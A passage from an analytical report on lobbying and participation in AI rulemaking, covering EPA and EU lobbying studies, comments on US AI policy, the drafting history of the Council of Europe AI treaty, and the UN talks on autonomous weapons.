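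The lawsuits provide better evidence. Congress had told the EPA to base its limits for existing plants on the cleanest 12 percent of them, so a court could check a rule against something other than the EPA's own proposal. Courts reached judgment on six of the rules, and environmental groups won challenges to five. In some cases the EPA had set no limit on a pollutant because most plants had not yet found a way to control it. Congress's standard goes some way towards meeting Carpenter and Moss's first test, which requires a checkable account of the public interest. But six rules out of 90 is a small sample, and groups tend to sue when they expect to win.

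Lobbying can continue after the agency has finished its draft, because a White House office, OIRA, reviews important rules. Haeder and Yackee found that rules tended to change more when this office was lobbied more. In *New Research Affirms That Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*, the Center for Progressive Reform takes these results to mean that the process tends to favour business. It campaigns for stronger regulation, so it has a stake in that interpretation.

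### When and why business loses in the EU

*Interest group success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015) found nearly the opposite. The study covers what 1,043 companies, associations and citizen groups wanted on 112 disputed issues in 70 proposals that the European Commission made between 2008 and 2010. An actor counted as successful if the final law was closer to what it wanted than the existing policy had been. By this measure, citizen groups did better than business.

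Dür and colleagues explain this by the Commission's own interests. New laws increase its powers and justify its budget. Outside agriculture it has little money to distribute, so it mostly proposes regulation. Companies often prefer the existing policy, with few EU rules or none, while citizen groups want stricter standards and become the Commission's allies. The Commission also avoids proposals it expects to fail. Business has therefore often lost something by the time a proposal appears, and lobbies to limit the loss.

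Business did better when an issue caused little conflict and when the European Parliament had a limited role. Members of the Parliament have to win elections and are easier for citizen groups to reach. When few groups are involved and the Parliament has little say, officials and governments can settle the matter among themselves, and companies are good at lobbying them directly.

The study covers only the period after the Commission has published a proposal, so it would miss a law that companies had stopped the Commission from proposing. In *From REACH to the Regulation of Financial Services*, Marshall, Dür and Bernhagen later looked for this kind of influence in case studies of chemicals, finance and trade, and rejected the objection. But they accepted that the original study had missed business successes in decisions that aren't legislation. Their book, *The Political Influence of Business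 in the European Union*, concludes more cautiously that business is no more influential than other interests.

The exception for non-legislative decisions matters a lot for AI because the Parliament voted on the AI Act but doesn't vote on the wording of the technical standards or the code of practice, which supply the Act's details. A finding that business often loses in EU lawmaking is therefore some evidence about the Act, but much weaker evidence about the standards and the code.

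### The same law from two starting points

The American and European results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measure success from different starting points. Wagner and colleagues use the first published proposal, while Dür and colleagues use the policy that existed before the proposal.

Suppose strictness runs from 0 to 10. Existing policy is at 1, and business wants to keep it there. A citizen group wants 9, the Commission proposes 8, and the final law is at 6.

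| Starting point | Business (wants 1) | Citizen group (wants 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Existing policy (1) | Ends 5 units further from its goal | Ends 5 units closer |
| First proposal (8) | Ends 2 units closer | Ends 2 units further away |

The outcome was worse for business than existing policy but better than the proposal. The toxic air rules probably follow the same pattern. Most of the changes weakened the proposals, but the final rules still placed more limits on plants than they would have had without the rules.

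Neither measure of success shows influence. If the Commission had wanted 6 all along and proposed 8 to leave room for bargaining, business would seem to have gained 2 units even though it had no effect. If companies had instead persuaded the Commission to propose 6 rather than 8, and the law had passed unchanged, a study that started from the proposal would find no gain for business. Dür and colleagues also distinguish success from influence, saying that an actor may get what it wants through luck, although luck alone shouldn't consistently favour one type of group.

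The explanation for why business loses also depends on the Commission wanting more regulation. That wasn't so in 2025, when the Commission proposed to simplify the AI Act. Companies then wanted to change existing policy rather than defend it, and the delay that followed was a gain for them compared with the law as it stood.

### What groups asked for in the EU's AI consultation

To tell whether an AI rule moved towards business, we need to know what business wanted. The Commission held a public consultation in 2020, a year before it proposed the AI Act. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analysed 505 responses from organisations in the EU. Companies and business associations submitted 201 of them.

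The questionnaire asked how important various concerns and legal requirements were, on a scale from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important). Tallberg and colleagues averaged six answers about concerns, such as danger to safety or discrimination. They did the same with six answers about mandatory requirements, including human oversight, record-keeping and clear liability rules. The estimated averages were:

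| Type of organisation | Concern about AI | Support for mandatory requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Other, including trade unions | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were consistently less worried than other groups and wanted laxer rules, but they differed by only about half a point on mandatory requirements. On average, every type of organisation considered these requirements important. Technology companies scored 4.06 and other businesses 4.22, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap between business and other groups was larger in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors.

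The small gap probably understates the disagreement. A company can easily tell the Commission that human oversight is important, but the dispute begins when somebody has to define oversight and pay for it. In the written answers, one technology association warned that strict liability would have a "chilling effect on innovation", while a migrants' rights group wanted outside evaluators to check compliance. The scores may also overstate companies' support, since Wei and colleagues found that many companies support regulation less in private than in public. Because the consultation took place before ChatGPT existed, it provides little evidence of what developers want from rules on general-purpose models.

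### What evidence AI comments contain

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of information capture in American comments. They chose 40 requests for comment on AI from ten federal agencies. Each request had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance, and together they had drawn 13,698 comments. Removing very short comments, most of them from individuals, and copies of campaign letters left 2,664.

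A language model extracted each sentence that cited a source, together with the link, footnote or reference. Tran and colleagues compared its work with 101 comments that they had marked by hand. It found about 90 percent of the citing sentences, and about 82 percent of those it picked out were correct. They then sorted the sources into research articles, legal texts, government documents and websites. A statistical model estimated how many sources each kind of commenter would cite in a comment of typical length, allowing for differences between organisations and between requests. Its results work out as follows:

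| Commenter | Sources cited at equal length |
|---|---|
| Universities | 9.6 |
| Civil society organisations | 9.3 |
| Government bodies | 8.6 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 |
| Companies | 4.0 |
| Individuals | 2.5 |

The top four groups did not differ from one another by a statistically significant amount, but all four cited clearly more than companies did. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as companies did, and civil society organisations more than three times as many. Companies relied mostly on websites. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the companies' rate, which may be because companies describe their experience and leave the legal case to their associations.

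About half of the company comments cited the company's own work, but other organisations did this about as often. Of the 779 commenters, 38 accounted for 55 percent of all self-citations, and these 38 included 13 civil society groups and 10 companies. Heavy self-citation seems to be a habit of particular organisations rather than of industry.

Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone don't look like a means of information capture. Their data support only the narrower claim that companies cite fewer outside sources. A company may cite little because it submits its own unpublished test results, which may tell an agency a great deal, or because it withholds bad results, which is part of what critics mean by information capture.

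Comparing comments of equal length also leaves out part of what those critics worry about, which is that a company could swamp an agency with many long comments. Companies sent 709 of the comments in the sample, more than any other group, but a comparison at equal length can't show whether their comments were also longer.

The number of sources cited also doesn't show whom officials believed. Tran and colleagues mention a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, who said they valued data and technical recommendations. Companies can supply both without citing sources. Tran and colleagues couldn't test influence themselves because many of the requests have not led to any regulation.

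### Following AI comments into the final text

No study appears to have traced comments on AI into a final text well enough to show influence. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Jeloka and Yashiro, 2025) examines industry, civil society and the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, which drew thousands of comments. The White House asked for comments before it had published a draft, so researchers can compare the requests only with the finished plan. If the plan matches what companies wanted, the administration may have listened to them or may already have agreed with them.

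Better software doesn't solve this problem. *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that matches lobby groups' position papers with politicians' speeches and amendments. The researchers say that a match means the two probably hold similar views, and that showing influence would take further checking.

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) looked for evidence that governments had used the comments they received in AI consultations in Australia, the United States and Colombia, which drew 510, 326 and 73 responses. It found little sign that officials had responded to the comments. Individuals submitted 74 percent of the American responses, so even a large majority of commenters may have little effect. But a government can adopt a suggestion without saying so, and the study did not compare drafts.

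California came closer to providing a usable test, because there are two versions of a report to compare. Experts advising the state published a draft on advanced AI in March 2025 and received more than 60 responses, at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), explains how they used the feedback. But it doesn't record who asked for what, and the experts who made the changes also wrote the account of them. The report also offers advice to lawmakers rather than setting rules.

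### Commenting on a text and drafting it

The American studies give some reason to think that business comments can help to weaken obscure technical rules, but they don't show by how much. They also can't be used to estimate how much influence companies gain by helping to draft rules. Because anyone can comment, the studies compare groups that commented more with groups that commented less. None compares rules that companies helped to draft with similar rules that companies didn't help to draft.

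Studies of comments can also entirely miss the effect of businesses drafting rules. Wagner and colleagues quote a corporate official who spent about nine months leading work on a 300-page draft regulation, which the company gave to the EPA before the agency had really begun its own. The official said it had "a tremendous impact". If the EPA had proposed that text and adopted it unchanged, a comparison of the proposal with the final rule would have shown no movement towards business.

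A seat on a drafting committee doesn't always give a company more influence than this kind of private contact, though, because the other members can object to the company's wording.

In the United States, a court can also overturn a rule if the agency disregarded comments without good reason. The experts who drafted the EU's code of practice faced no comparable risk when they set a comment aside. Commenters may therefore have less influence over an AI code than over an EPA rule, and drafters may have more.

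## The Council of Europe treaty before and after its drafting group was closed

The Council of Europe's AI treaty allows a more direct test of how a seat in the drafting group affects the rules than studies of comments do. The Council worked on the treaty from 2019 to 2024 and restricted the drafting to states partway through. Successive drafts are now public. The treaty became weaker on companies and individual rights after the restriction, but the dates of the changes and the governments' own positions suggest that much of this would have happened anyway.

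### From an open committee to a closed group

In September 2019 the Committee of Ministers set up a preparatory committee, known as CAHAI, to study whether a treaty on AI was feasible. Member states kept the formal power to decide. But civil society groups, academics and companies could speak, submit written proposals and join the working groups, according to Hoxtell. A public consultation in spring 2021 drew 260 responses. Respondents broadly favoured a binding treaty but disagreed about whether it should regulate companies directly.

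This open committee had already steered the project towards a general text, as Vladislava Stoyanova, a legal scholar at Lund University, describes in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). CAHAI's 2020 feasibility study set out the option of a framework convention, which lays down broad principles and leaves governments a lot of discretion, while an ordinary convention imposes more concrete duties and gives people rights. The study listed three advantages of a framework: detailed duties might be premature, more states would agree to be bound, and rigid rules could hold back innovation. CAHAI also recommended writing the treaty so that states outside Europe could join. Rights groups could still join the working groups at that point, so their later exclusion doesn't explain why the project moved in this direction.

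The negotiating committee took over in 2022. Its chair, Thomas Schneider, circulated a first draft in June as his own proposal, and governments, companies and civil society groups had all commented on it by early September. Then the talks slowed. The EU was still writing its AI Act and didn't want a treaty that conflicted with it. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* cites a press report that the European Commission told EU governments in August to stop taking part in the negotiations. In November the Commission got a mandate to negotiate, and Hoxtell dates the start of serious bargaining to spring 2023.

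The committee had already closed the drafting group to observers in January 2023. The International Chamber of Commerce named the United States as the government behind the proposal. Statewatch cites a Euractiv article whose anonymous sources said the same, and added that the secretariat had given in to American pressure because it wanted the United States to sign. The two accounts may not be independent, since the Chamber or another excluded observer could have been one of Euractiv's sources.

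Euractiv reported that the United States wanted to keep countries' positions from becoming public. Officials similarly told Hoxtell that governments would speak more candidly in a states-only group, because someone had been leaking their positions, and that the group would work faster. At the committee's next meeting, Schneider complained about the leaks and made the usual case for private negotiation, that delegates must be able to take positions "without being quoted in public".

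Confidentiality at the Council of Europe predates the AI treaty. Stoyanova notes that the Committee of Ministers refused in 1965 to publish the preparatory papers of its treaties. When she asked about the AI treaty's papers in 2025, the secretariat told her that they were not public either. But the committee could have tried to keep governments' positions secret without excluding all observers from the drafting, by admitting a few and holding them to the same rules as the delegates. Governments could reply that those rules had already failed to stop the leaks.

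The excluded observers kept their seats in the plenary, the full committee that discussed the drafting group's text. Hoxtell counts 68 representatives of civil society, academia and industry formally involved in the negotiations. Civil society groups often repeated their written comments on the drafts aloud in the plenary to make sure the committee had registered them.

### How the text changed

The drafts differ most on six subjects:

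| Subject | June 2022 | January 2023 | July 2023 | December 2023 | March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Covered | Covered | Not mentioned | Rival options | Each state chooses its approach |
| Dealing with a machine | Right to know, and a human alternative where appropriate | Same | Same, unless it is obvious | Notice only | Notice only |
| Human review of decisions | Named right | Named right | General safeguards | General safeguards | General safeguards |
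| Risk assessment | Common method | Guidance that developers and users must act on | Detailed duty on states | Same, still disputed | Duty on states |
| Harmful uses | List of bans | Bans possible | States must create a way to ban uses | Same, still disputed | Bans possible |
| National security | Covered, with limits | Covered, with limits | Existing legal exceptions | Rival exemptions | Exempt |

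The Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) was the most ambitious version. It applied to AI systems whether the activities involving them were "undertaken by public or private actors". (Statewatch's commentary mistakenly describes it as covering only the public sector.) It introduced the term "artificial intelligence subject" for anyone whose rights or interests were affected by a decision that relied on AI. These people could demand human review when an AI system took or substantially shaped a decision that affected their rights, and they were to receive an explanation in plain language where appropriate. The draft banned social scoring that unfairly restricted access to essential services, and prohibited public authorities from using biometrics to identify people or infer their emotions.

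The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) replaced the list of bans with a duty on each state to make it possible to ban some uses. It dropped the plain-language explanation and narrowed the scope to particular settings, such as decisions by public authorities and services in essential areas like health, housing and finance. It still covered companies and kept the right to human review and the right to know that one is dealing with an AI system.

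This draft is dated 6 January 2023, days before the meeting at which the committee turned the observers away. Schneider had prepared it with the secretariat after a round of comments open to civil society and companies. The states-only drafting group therefore can't have removed the bans. Global Partners Digital (2023), a civil society group, called the January draft "a step in the right direction" but asked for more comprehensive protection.

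The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published in July, made the biggest changes. It removed the reference to public and private actors and the definitions of AI providers, users and subjects. It replaced the right to human review with "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" under existing law. It also excluded most research and development from the treaty unless testing or use could interfere with human rights. Civil society groups had anticipated some of these changes. In a joint statement a few days earlier, published by Digitale Gesellschaft (2023), they objected to reformulating established rights "as mere principles".

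But the July draft also strengthened some duties. The January draft required states only to give developers and users guidance on assessing risks and make sure that they acted on it. The July draft required states themselves to take measures to identify and reduce risks, to require documentation and, where appropriate, to require publication and testing before first use. It kept the right to know and, where appropriate, the option of dealing with a human. It also lowered the number of ratifications needed from six to five, which made the treaty easier to bring into force but not weaker.

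Some clauses in the July draft came from the chair, Schneider, rather than the closed drafting group. An asterisk marks clauses that he had proposed and the committee had not yet discussed, including the new ones on scope, remedies and risk. He wrote these after a first round of negotiations, so he presumably knew what governments would accept, but they show what he thought could pass rather than what the drafting group had agreed.

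Stoyanova treats the treaty as having stopped regulating companies directly in July, which seems slightly too early. The July text covered any AI system with the potential to interfere with human rights, whoever ran it. In December, the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) kept nearly the same wording as Option A. The main obligations in Option B covered only public authorities and those acting for them. Option C covered everyone but let states deal with the risks from companies "progressively". Option B would have been unnecessary if the July wording had already left companies out. Governments settled the question between December 2023 and March 2024.

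Another protection became weaker between July and December. The right to know that one is dealing with an AI system became a duty on states to ensure, or perhaps only to "seek to" ensure, that people were notified, and the option of a human alternative disappeared. During these months the secretariat was organising informal meetings of the drafting group to settle outstanding issues. Of all the changes, this one is the most likely to have come from the closed group, although the whole committee also went through the text in that period.

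### The choice that Article 3 gives states

The committee finished its work in March 2024 and sent the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on artificial intelligence* (2024) to the Committee of Ministers for adoption. Article 3 sets the convention's scope.

If a welfare office uses AI to decide whose payments to stop, the treaty's obligations apply in full. They also apply if the office hires a company to run the system, because the company is then acting on behalf of a public authority. If a bank uses similar software to refuse loans, the treaty places no obligations on the bank, but the state must "address risks and impacts" from the bank's use of AI. The state can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen.

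The second choice gives governments a lot of discretion. Stoyanova quotes the Explanatory Report, a commentary that the committee negotiated alongside the treaty, which allows administrative and even voluntary measures and doesn't necessarily require new legislation. A government could probably argue that it had complied with the treaty by encouraging banks to follow a voluntary code.

Hoxtell describes this outcome as an opt-in, since companies fall outside the obligations unless a state decides to include them. He expects this to make the treaty less effective. Stoyanova, who is less pessimistic, finds the two choices hard to tell apart and argues that even the looser one obliges governments to protect people from companies, much as the European Convention on Human Rights does. She is right that no party may ignore the private sector. But the duty is so vague that it would be hard to show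 that a government had broken it, so in practice Hoxtell's assessment is probably more accurate.

### Whether closing the group caused the change

The first argument for blaming the closed group is timing. Drafts from before January 2023 covered companies and gave people named rights, and the final treaty does neither in the same way. Observers could not object while governments were choosing the words, and short deadlines and restricted papers made it hard to respond afterwards. Excluding observers might also have made it easier for a reluctant government to refuse without being blamed, as in the veto example.

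The timing is much less convincing because serious bargaining began within a few months of the group's closure. Schneider and the secretariat had prepared both of the early drafts, and governments had agreed to neither. A chair's opening proposal would probably have been made somewhat less ambitious at that stage even if every observer had been present. Comparing the drafts from before and after January 2023 therefore measures the combined effect of closure and bargaining.

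Participation also changed in another way at almost the same time, because after November 2022 the Commission negotiated for all EU member states and worked hard to keep them united. According to Statewatch, several delegations had asked in comments submitted by September 2022 for the treaty to cover the private sector. A rights group that persuaded one EU government in 2022 could hope that government would speak up in the committee, but from 2023 it would have needed to persuade the Commission. This change may have reduced civil society's influence as much as losing access to the drafting group did, and it would have done so even if the group had stayed open.

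The strongest evidence against closure as the cause is that the United States never changed its position on companies. Hoxtell reports that American officials said from the beginning that they could accept binding rules only for public uses of AI. They made an exception for companies working for public agencies, because existing American law and policy already allowed for that. Congress had not decided how to regulate other companies, and the Biden administration could not commit to powers it didn't have, however good an observer's argument was. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the American position. As early as 2022, British comments lacked other delegations' call to cover companies.

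The Europeans could have insisted that the treaty cover companies. The Commission argued that it should do so by default, with states allowed to exempt them, and said that leaving companies out would undermine the treaty. But the Commission, like Germany, France, Spain and several other EU governments, cared more about getting many countries to join. It was easy to concede the point because the AI Act would regulate companies in the EU whatever the treaty required. The Commission settled for a rule that each state must declare how it will treat companies.

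The last weeks of the negotiations partly test whether secrecy mattered, because by then outside groups knew the options and could campaign publicly. The December draft was public and set out the rival options side by side, and journalists had reported which governments wanted to leave companies out. On 5 March 2024 about 100 organisations signed ECNL's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024), which asked governments to cover the public and private sectors equally and to reject blanket exemptions for national security and defence. ECNL, a legal centre for non-profit groups, also represented a body of international organisations in the committee, and the observers among the groups still had their seats in the plenary. They didn't get equal coverage, and national security stayed outside the treaty.

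Closing the drafting group may still have had an effect. Governments' positions may have hardened by March, and observers might have persuaded some of them if they had been in the group a year earlier. But the closure isn't needed to explain the company exemption, because a government whose signature the others badly wanted would not sign without the exemption. The closure could have mattered more for provisions that no large government had made a condition of signing, such as the option of dealing with a human. Nobody outside the negotiations can check this, because the record of who proposed what remains secret.

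### Companies and national security

Companies including Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Telefónica took part in the wider negotiations, but the committee shut them out of the drafting group, as it did the rights groups. The text moved in the companies' favour after they were excluded, so it is hard to argue that they used the closed group to weaken the treaty.

They also made little effort to change it. American companies expected the treaty to create no new rules for them, and European ones were going to face the AI Act anyway, so both kept their contributions short. If companies had lobbied successfully in Washington beforehand, the American negotiating position would already have reflected their views, whether or not they had a seat in Strasbourg.

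National security fits the story even less well. The two early drafts excluded only national defence, so the treaty could cover intelligence agencies and border surveillance, although states could restrict some of the rights in it. The United States wanted to keep national security in the treaty. Its officials reasoned that governments with poor human rights records, such as China's, would then have to accept limits on their security services' use of AI in order to join. They also thought that democracies should not set a precedent for exceptions in the name of security.

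The EU kept national security out of the treaty. During the AI Act negotiations, its member states had insisted that national security was their own responsibility under the EU's founding treaties, and they got a broad exemption from the Act. They then gave the Commission no mandate to include national security in the Council of Europe treaty. The United States eventually accepted that the EU and other states could not change their position, and Article 3 of the treaty exempts national security.

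The United States, which reportedly asked for the closed group, won the dispute over companies but lost the one over national security to the EU. These were the two largest disputes, and in both, the side that could not accept an obligation defeated the side that wanted it, as the bargaining view predicts. Industry influence might explain the exemption for companies but not the one for national security, and neither exemption depended on how many observers the committee admitted.

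### What civil society won

Civil society groups did get some of what they wanted. Hoxtell credits them with Article 16's requirement that states assess AI's impact on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. He also credits them with the Explanatory Report's passage on environmental impact assessments, and with the wording that qualifies the national security exemption.

The drafts suggest that the first of these preserved an existing duty rather than adding a new one. The 2022 draft already had a duty to assess risks and impacts. The January 2023 draft reduced it to guidance, and the July draft restored it in more detail. In December the whole article was in square brackets, which mark text that governments haven't agreed on. The duty survived, and keeping it at that stage may well have taken persuasion. Its return in July also shows that a provision could become stronger while the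 drafting group was closed.

The environmental passage was a smaller gain. The December draft had a separate principle on preserving health, with the environment in brackets. The final treaty's seven principles include neither. The Explanatory Report can help courts interpret the treaty, but it isn't an authoritative interpretation and doesn't bind states.

The national security wording is harder to assess. Under Article 3, states need not apply the treaty to national security activities, on the understanding that these are "conducted in a manner consistent with applicable international law", including human rights law, and with respect for democratic institutions and processes. That is better than an exemption with no mention of human rights. But one of the December options already had very similar words, and it exempted such activities only "if" they met this standard. Critics could have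 used that condition to argue that the treaty covered unlawful surveillance, which is harder to argue from an understanding. The groups may have won the reference to human rights but seen it weakened in the final round.

Hoxtell bases most of these claims on a single interview each, and the drafts don't record who proposed each change. Still, the gains are specific enough to suggest that observers kept some influence after they were shut out of the drafting group. They could speak in the plenary, and some governments apparently listened when agreeing meant giving up little.

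### Signatures and ratifications

The treaty opened for signature in September 2024, and Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, the four governments that had pressed for flexibility on companies. The EU signed on behalf of its 27 member states, so the 21 signatures cover many more than 21 countries.

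Only the EU has ratified the treaty. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU then ratified on 15 May 2026, and the Dutch Treaty Database still listed no other ratification in late October. The treaty needs five ratifications, followed by a waiting period of at least three months, so it was not in force in December 2026.

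The EU declared that it would apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies by implementing the AI Act. This formally gives full coverage but adds little to what companies in the EU already had to do. Of the other signatories, only Norway and Ukraine have made declarations about companies. The rest don't have to until they ratify.

The governments that gave up covering companies by default did so largely to bring the United States into the treaty. Hoxtell thinks the Trump administration is highly unlikely to ratify it. If he is right, the concession secured an American signature but no American obligations. It will then have been worthwhile only if states such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom ratify a treaty they would otherwise have rejected.

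## United Nations talks in which every state has a seat

The governments whose signatures mattered most largely decided what the Council of Europe treaty left out. In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, any member state can block a text. Once activated, these weapons identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty with 128 member states whose separate protocols regulate particular weapons, such as mines and booby traps.

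Wide participation has not been enough to produce strong rules in these talks. The main military powers attend with the same formal rights as every other state, and campaign groups can speak. In November 2026, after more than a decade of discussion, the members failed to agree even to start negotiating a treaty.

### Who attends and what they can do

A group of government experts has led the work since 2017. According to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), the group's mandate for 2024 to 2026 was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, leaving open whether the instrument would be legally binding. In 2024 the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced a draft that delegates call the rolling text, and he kept revising it as states commented.

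Observers include states outside the CCW, international organisations and civil society groups. In January 2026 the chair held a separate online meeting with them to explain his latest changes and hear their suggestions, as Reaching Critical Will reported in *Chair of Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons holds informal consultations* (2026). Observers can also address the states directly. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered at the March session, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots singled out a paragraph on helping users understand their weapons and urged states to keep everything in the text on human control. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) submitted a paper discussing individual paragraphs of the draft final report.

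This seat gave the Red Cross some influence over the wording. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted the text to cover only "lethal" autonomous weapons, while most states feared that this would exempt weapons that injure people or damage property. The Red Cross suggested keeping the word but making clear that a weapon could still be covered if its use didn't kill anyone. Bruun and colleagues report that the idea won wide support, including at first from Israel and the United States. But as an observer, the Red Cross had no way to make either side accept it.

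The consensus rule is stricter than the Council of Europe's, because in practice members don't resort to a vote, even on procedure. Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026) describes how Russia used the rule against observers. The EU, an observer, had often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. In November 2026 Russia refused to approve the agendas of two CCW meetings unless observers spoke only at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". It also wanted their whole session to stop if any member complained. The United States, the United Kingdom and Panama objected, but both meetings ended without an agenda. One member could therefore threaten every observer's right to speak, although the others wanted to hear them.

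### What the working text gained and lost

The November 2024 version would have prohibited using autonomous weapons without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The phrase gained broad support because it let the necessary level of control vary with the situation. States still disagreed about its legal status. Austria, Pakistan and the Red Cross argued that the laws of war already require such control, while the United States called it useful guidance on how to comply with those laws, but not a requirement.

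States also disagreed about which weapons to cover. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the text to apply only to weapons that identify, select and engage targets, and warned that it would otherwise cover guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom thought that adding "identify" might make the scope too narrow. If an operator marked twenty vehicles as possible targets and a drone chose which to destroy, a government could argue that a human had identified the targets, so the rules didn't apply. The chair put the word back for 2026 and added a paragraph meant to prevent this kind of narrowing, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* explains.

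The biggest losses came at the very end. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), an Indian news agency's summary of reporting by the Washington Post and of criticism from Human Rights Watch, lists what the final negotiations in September changed:

| Subject | Before | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable and reliable operation | Required | Removed |
| Human review of targets that AI identifies | Required | Removed |
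| Ethical considerations | Required | Removed |
| Explaining and tracing a system's decisions | Included | Removed |
| Design and development of weapons | Included | Removed |
| Legal framework | International law | International humanitarian law only |
| Human control and judgement | Required | Kept |

International humanitarian law is the law of armed conflict. Narrowing the text to that body of law leaves out human rights law, which matters more if police use such weapons in peacetime.

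American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document on the last day. The UN switched off its cameras and the observers had to leave. Each of the two delegations had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number in many others. Xinhua (2026), China's state news agency, citing the same Post report, adds that smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits. A state with two diplomats had the same right to object as the United States, but was much less likely to notice in time what a deletion would do.

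A state with a veto has good reason to save its hardest objections for the end, so the cuts may not have resulted from the observers' removal, even though both happened on the same day. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) opens with the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so every earlier agreement was provisional. Sending the observers out may have made refusal less embarrassing, though only briefly, because people familiar with the talks told the Post who had demanded what. The two governments had also resisted before. Kahn (2021), in *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots*, reported that both were among the states that opposed new rules when an earlier round failed in December 2021, along with the United Kingdom, India and Israel.

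The text that survived still had substance. The Netherlands welcomed it as a breakthrough, according to The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026). Human Rights Watch complained in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report didn't reflect all the progress made, but still called it a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty. The United States, which had a veto, had also argued against treating human control as a legal requirement, but the final text treats such control as necessary for complying with the law.

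### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The CCW's members began a review conference on 16 November to decide what to do with the text. Support for a treaty had grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 members said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66, just over half of the membership.

Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days of negotiations on AI weapons in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries wanted to finish in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Whether the text was called a protocol or an "instrument" mattered a lot, because a protocol would bind every state that ratified it, while an "instrument" might be no more than a declaration.

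Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, then traces how the proposed mandate shrank:

| Time | Proposed mandate |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Main terms in dispute, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
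| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

Løvold's newsletter openly criticizes the result, and parts of this account rest on what delegates said in the corridors, but the outcome isn't in doubt. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) also reports that diplomats couldn't agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding text. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to American and Russian opposition.

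In the earlier example of a veto, a state that wanted coverage of 2 out of 10 would accept up to 4. A state that wants 0 would reject anything above 0 unless refusing would harm it in some way, which helps to explain why so many concessions achieved so little. Russia's delegation reportedly had no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. Blame didn't change its position, although everyone in the room knew who was objecting. Russia's government had already accepted years of condemnation over Ukraine and may not have minded more.

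The majority could have refused the final wording too. It would have had no mandate in the CCW, but it might have found it easier to argue for negotiating elsewhere. By accepting, it kept the United States and Russia in the talks, but it also agreed that the next stage would work by consensus.

### What a General Assembly majority can do

The UN General Assembly includes all 193 UN members and can decide by vote. In December 2025 it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decides by consensus, so any of those six states that belongs to it could have blocked the same text there.

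The resolution called on the CCW's members to finish their work "with a view to future negotiations". Assembly resolutions on such matters are only recommendations, but they can create meetings and put pressure on governments. An earlier resolution led to two days of talks in New York in May 2025, which 96 states attended along with civil society groups and academics. Participants discussed human rights and police use of autonomous weapons, two subjects that the CCW talks mostly leave aside. States without a diplomatic mission in Geneva could also take part more easily.

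Despite the pressure, the United States moved in the other direction. It voted for the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons but against the next one. Bruun and colleagues think the change of administration is one likely reason. The election seems to have affected the US position more than another year of meetings did. The United States also turned against a separate resolution on military AI, which it said could lead down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

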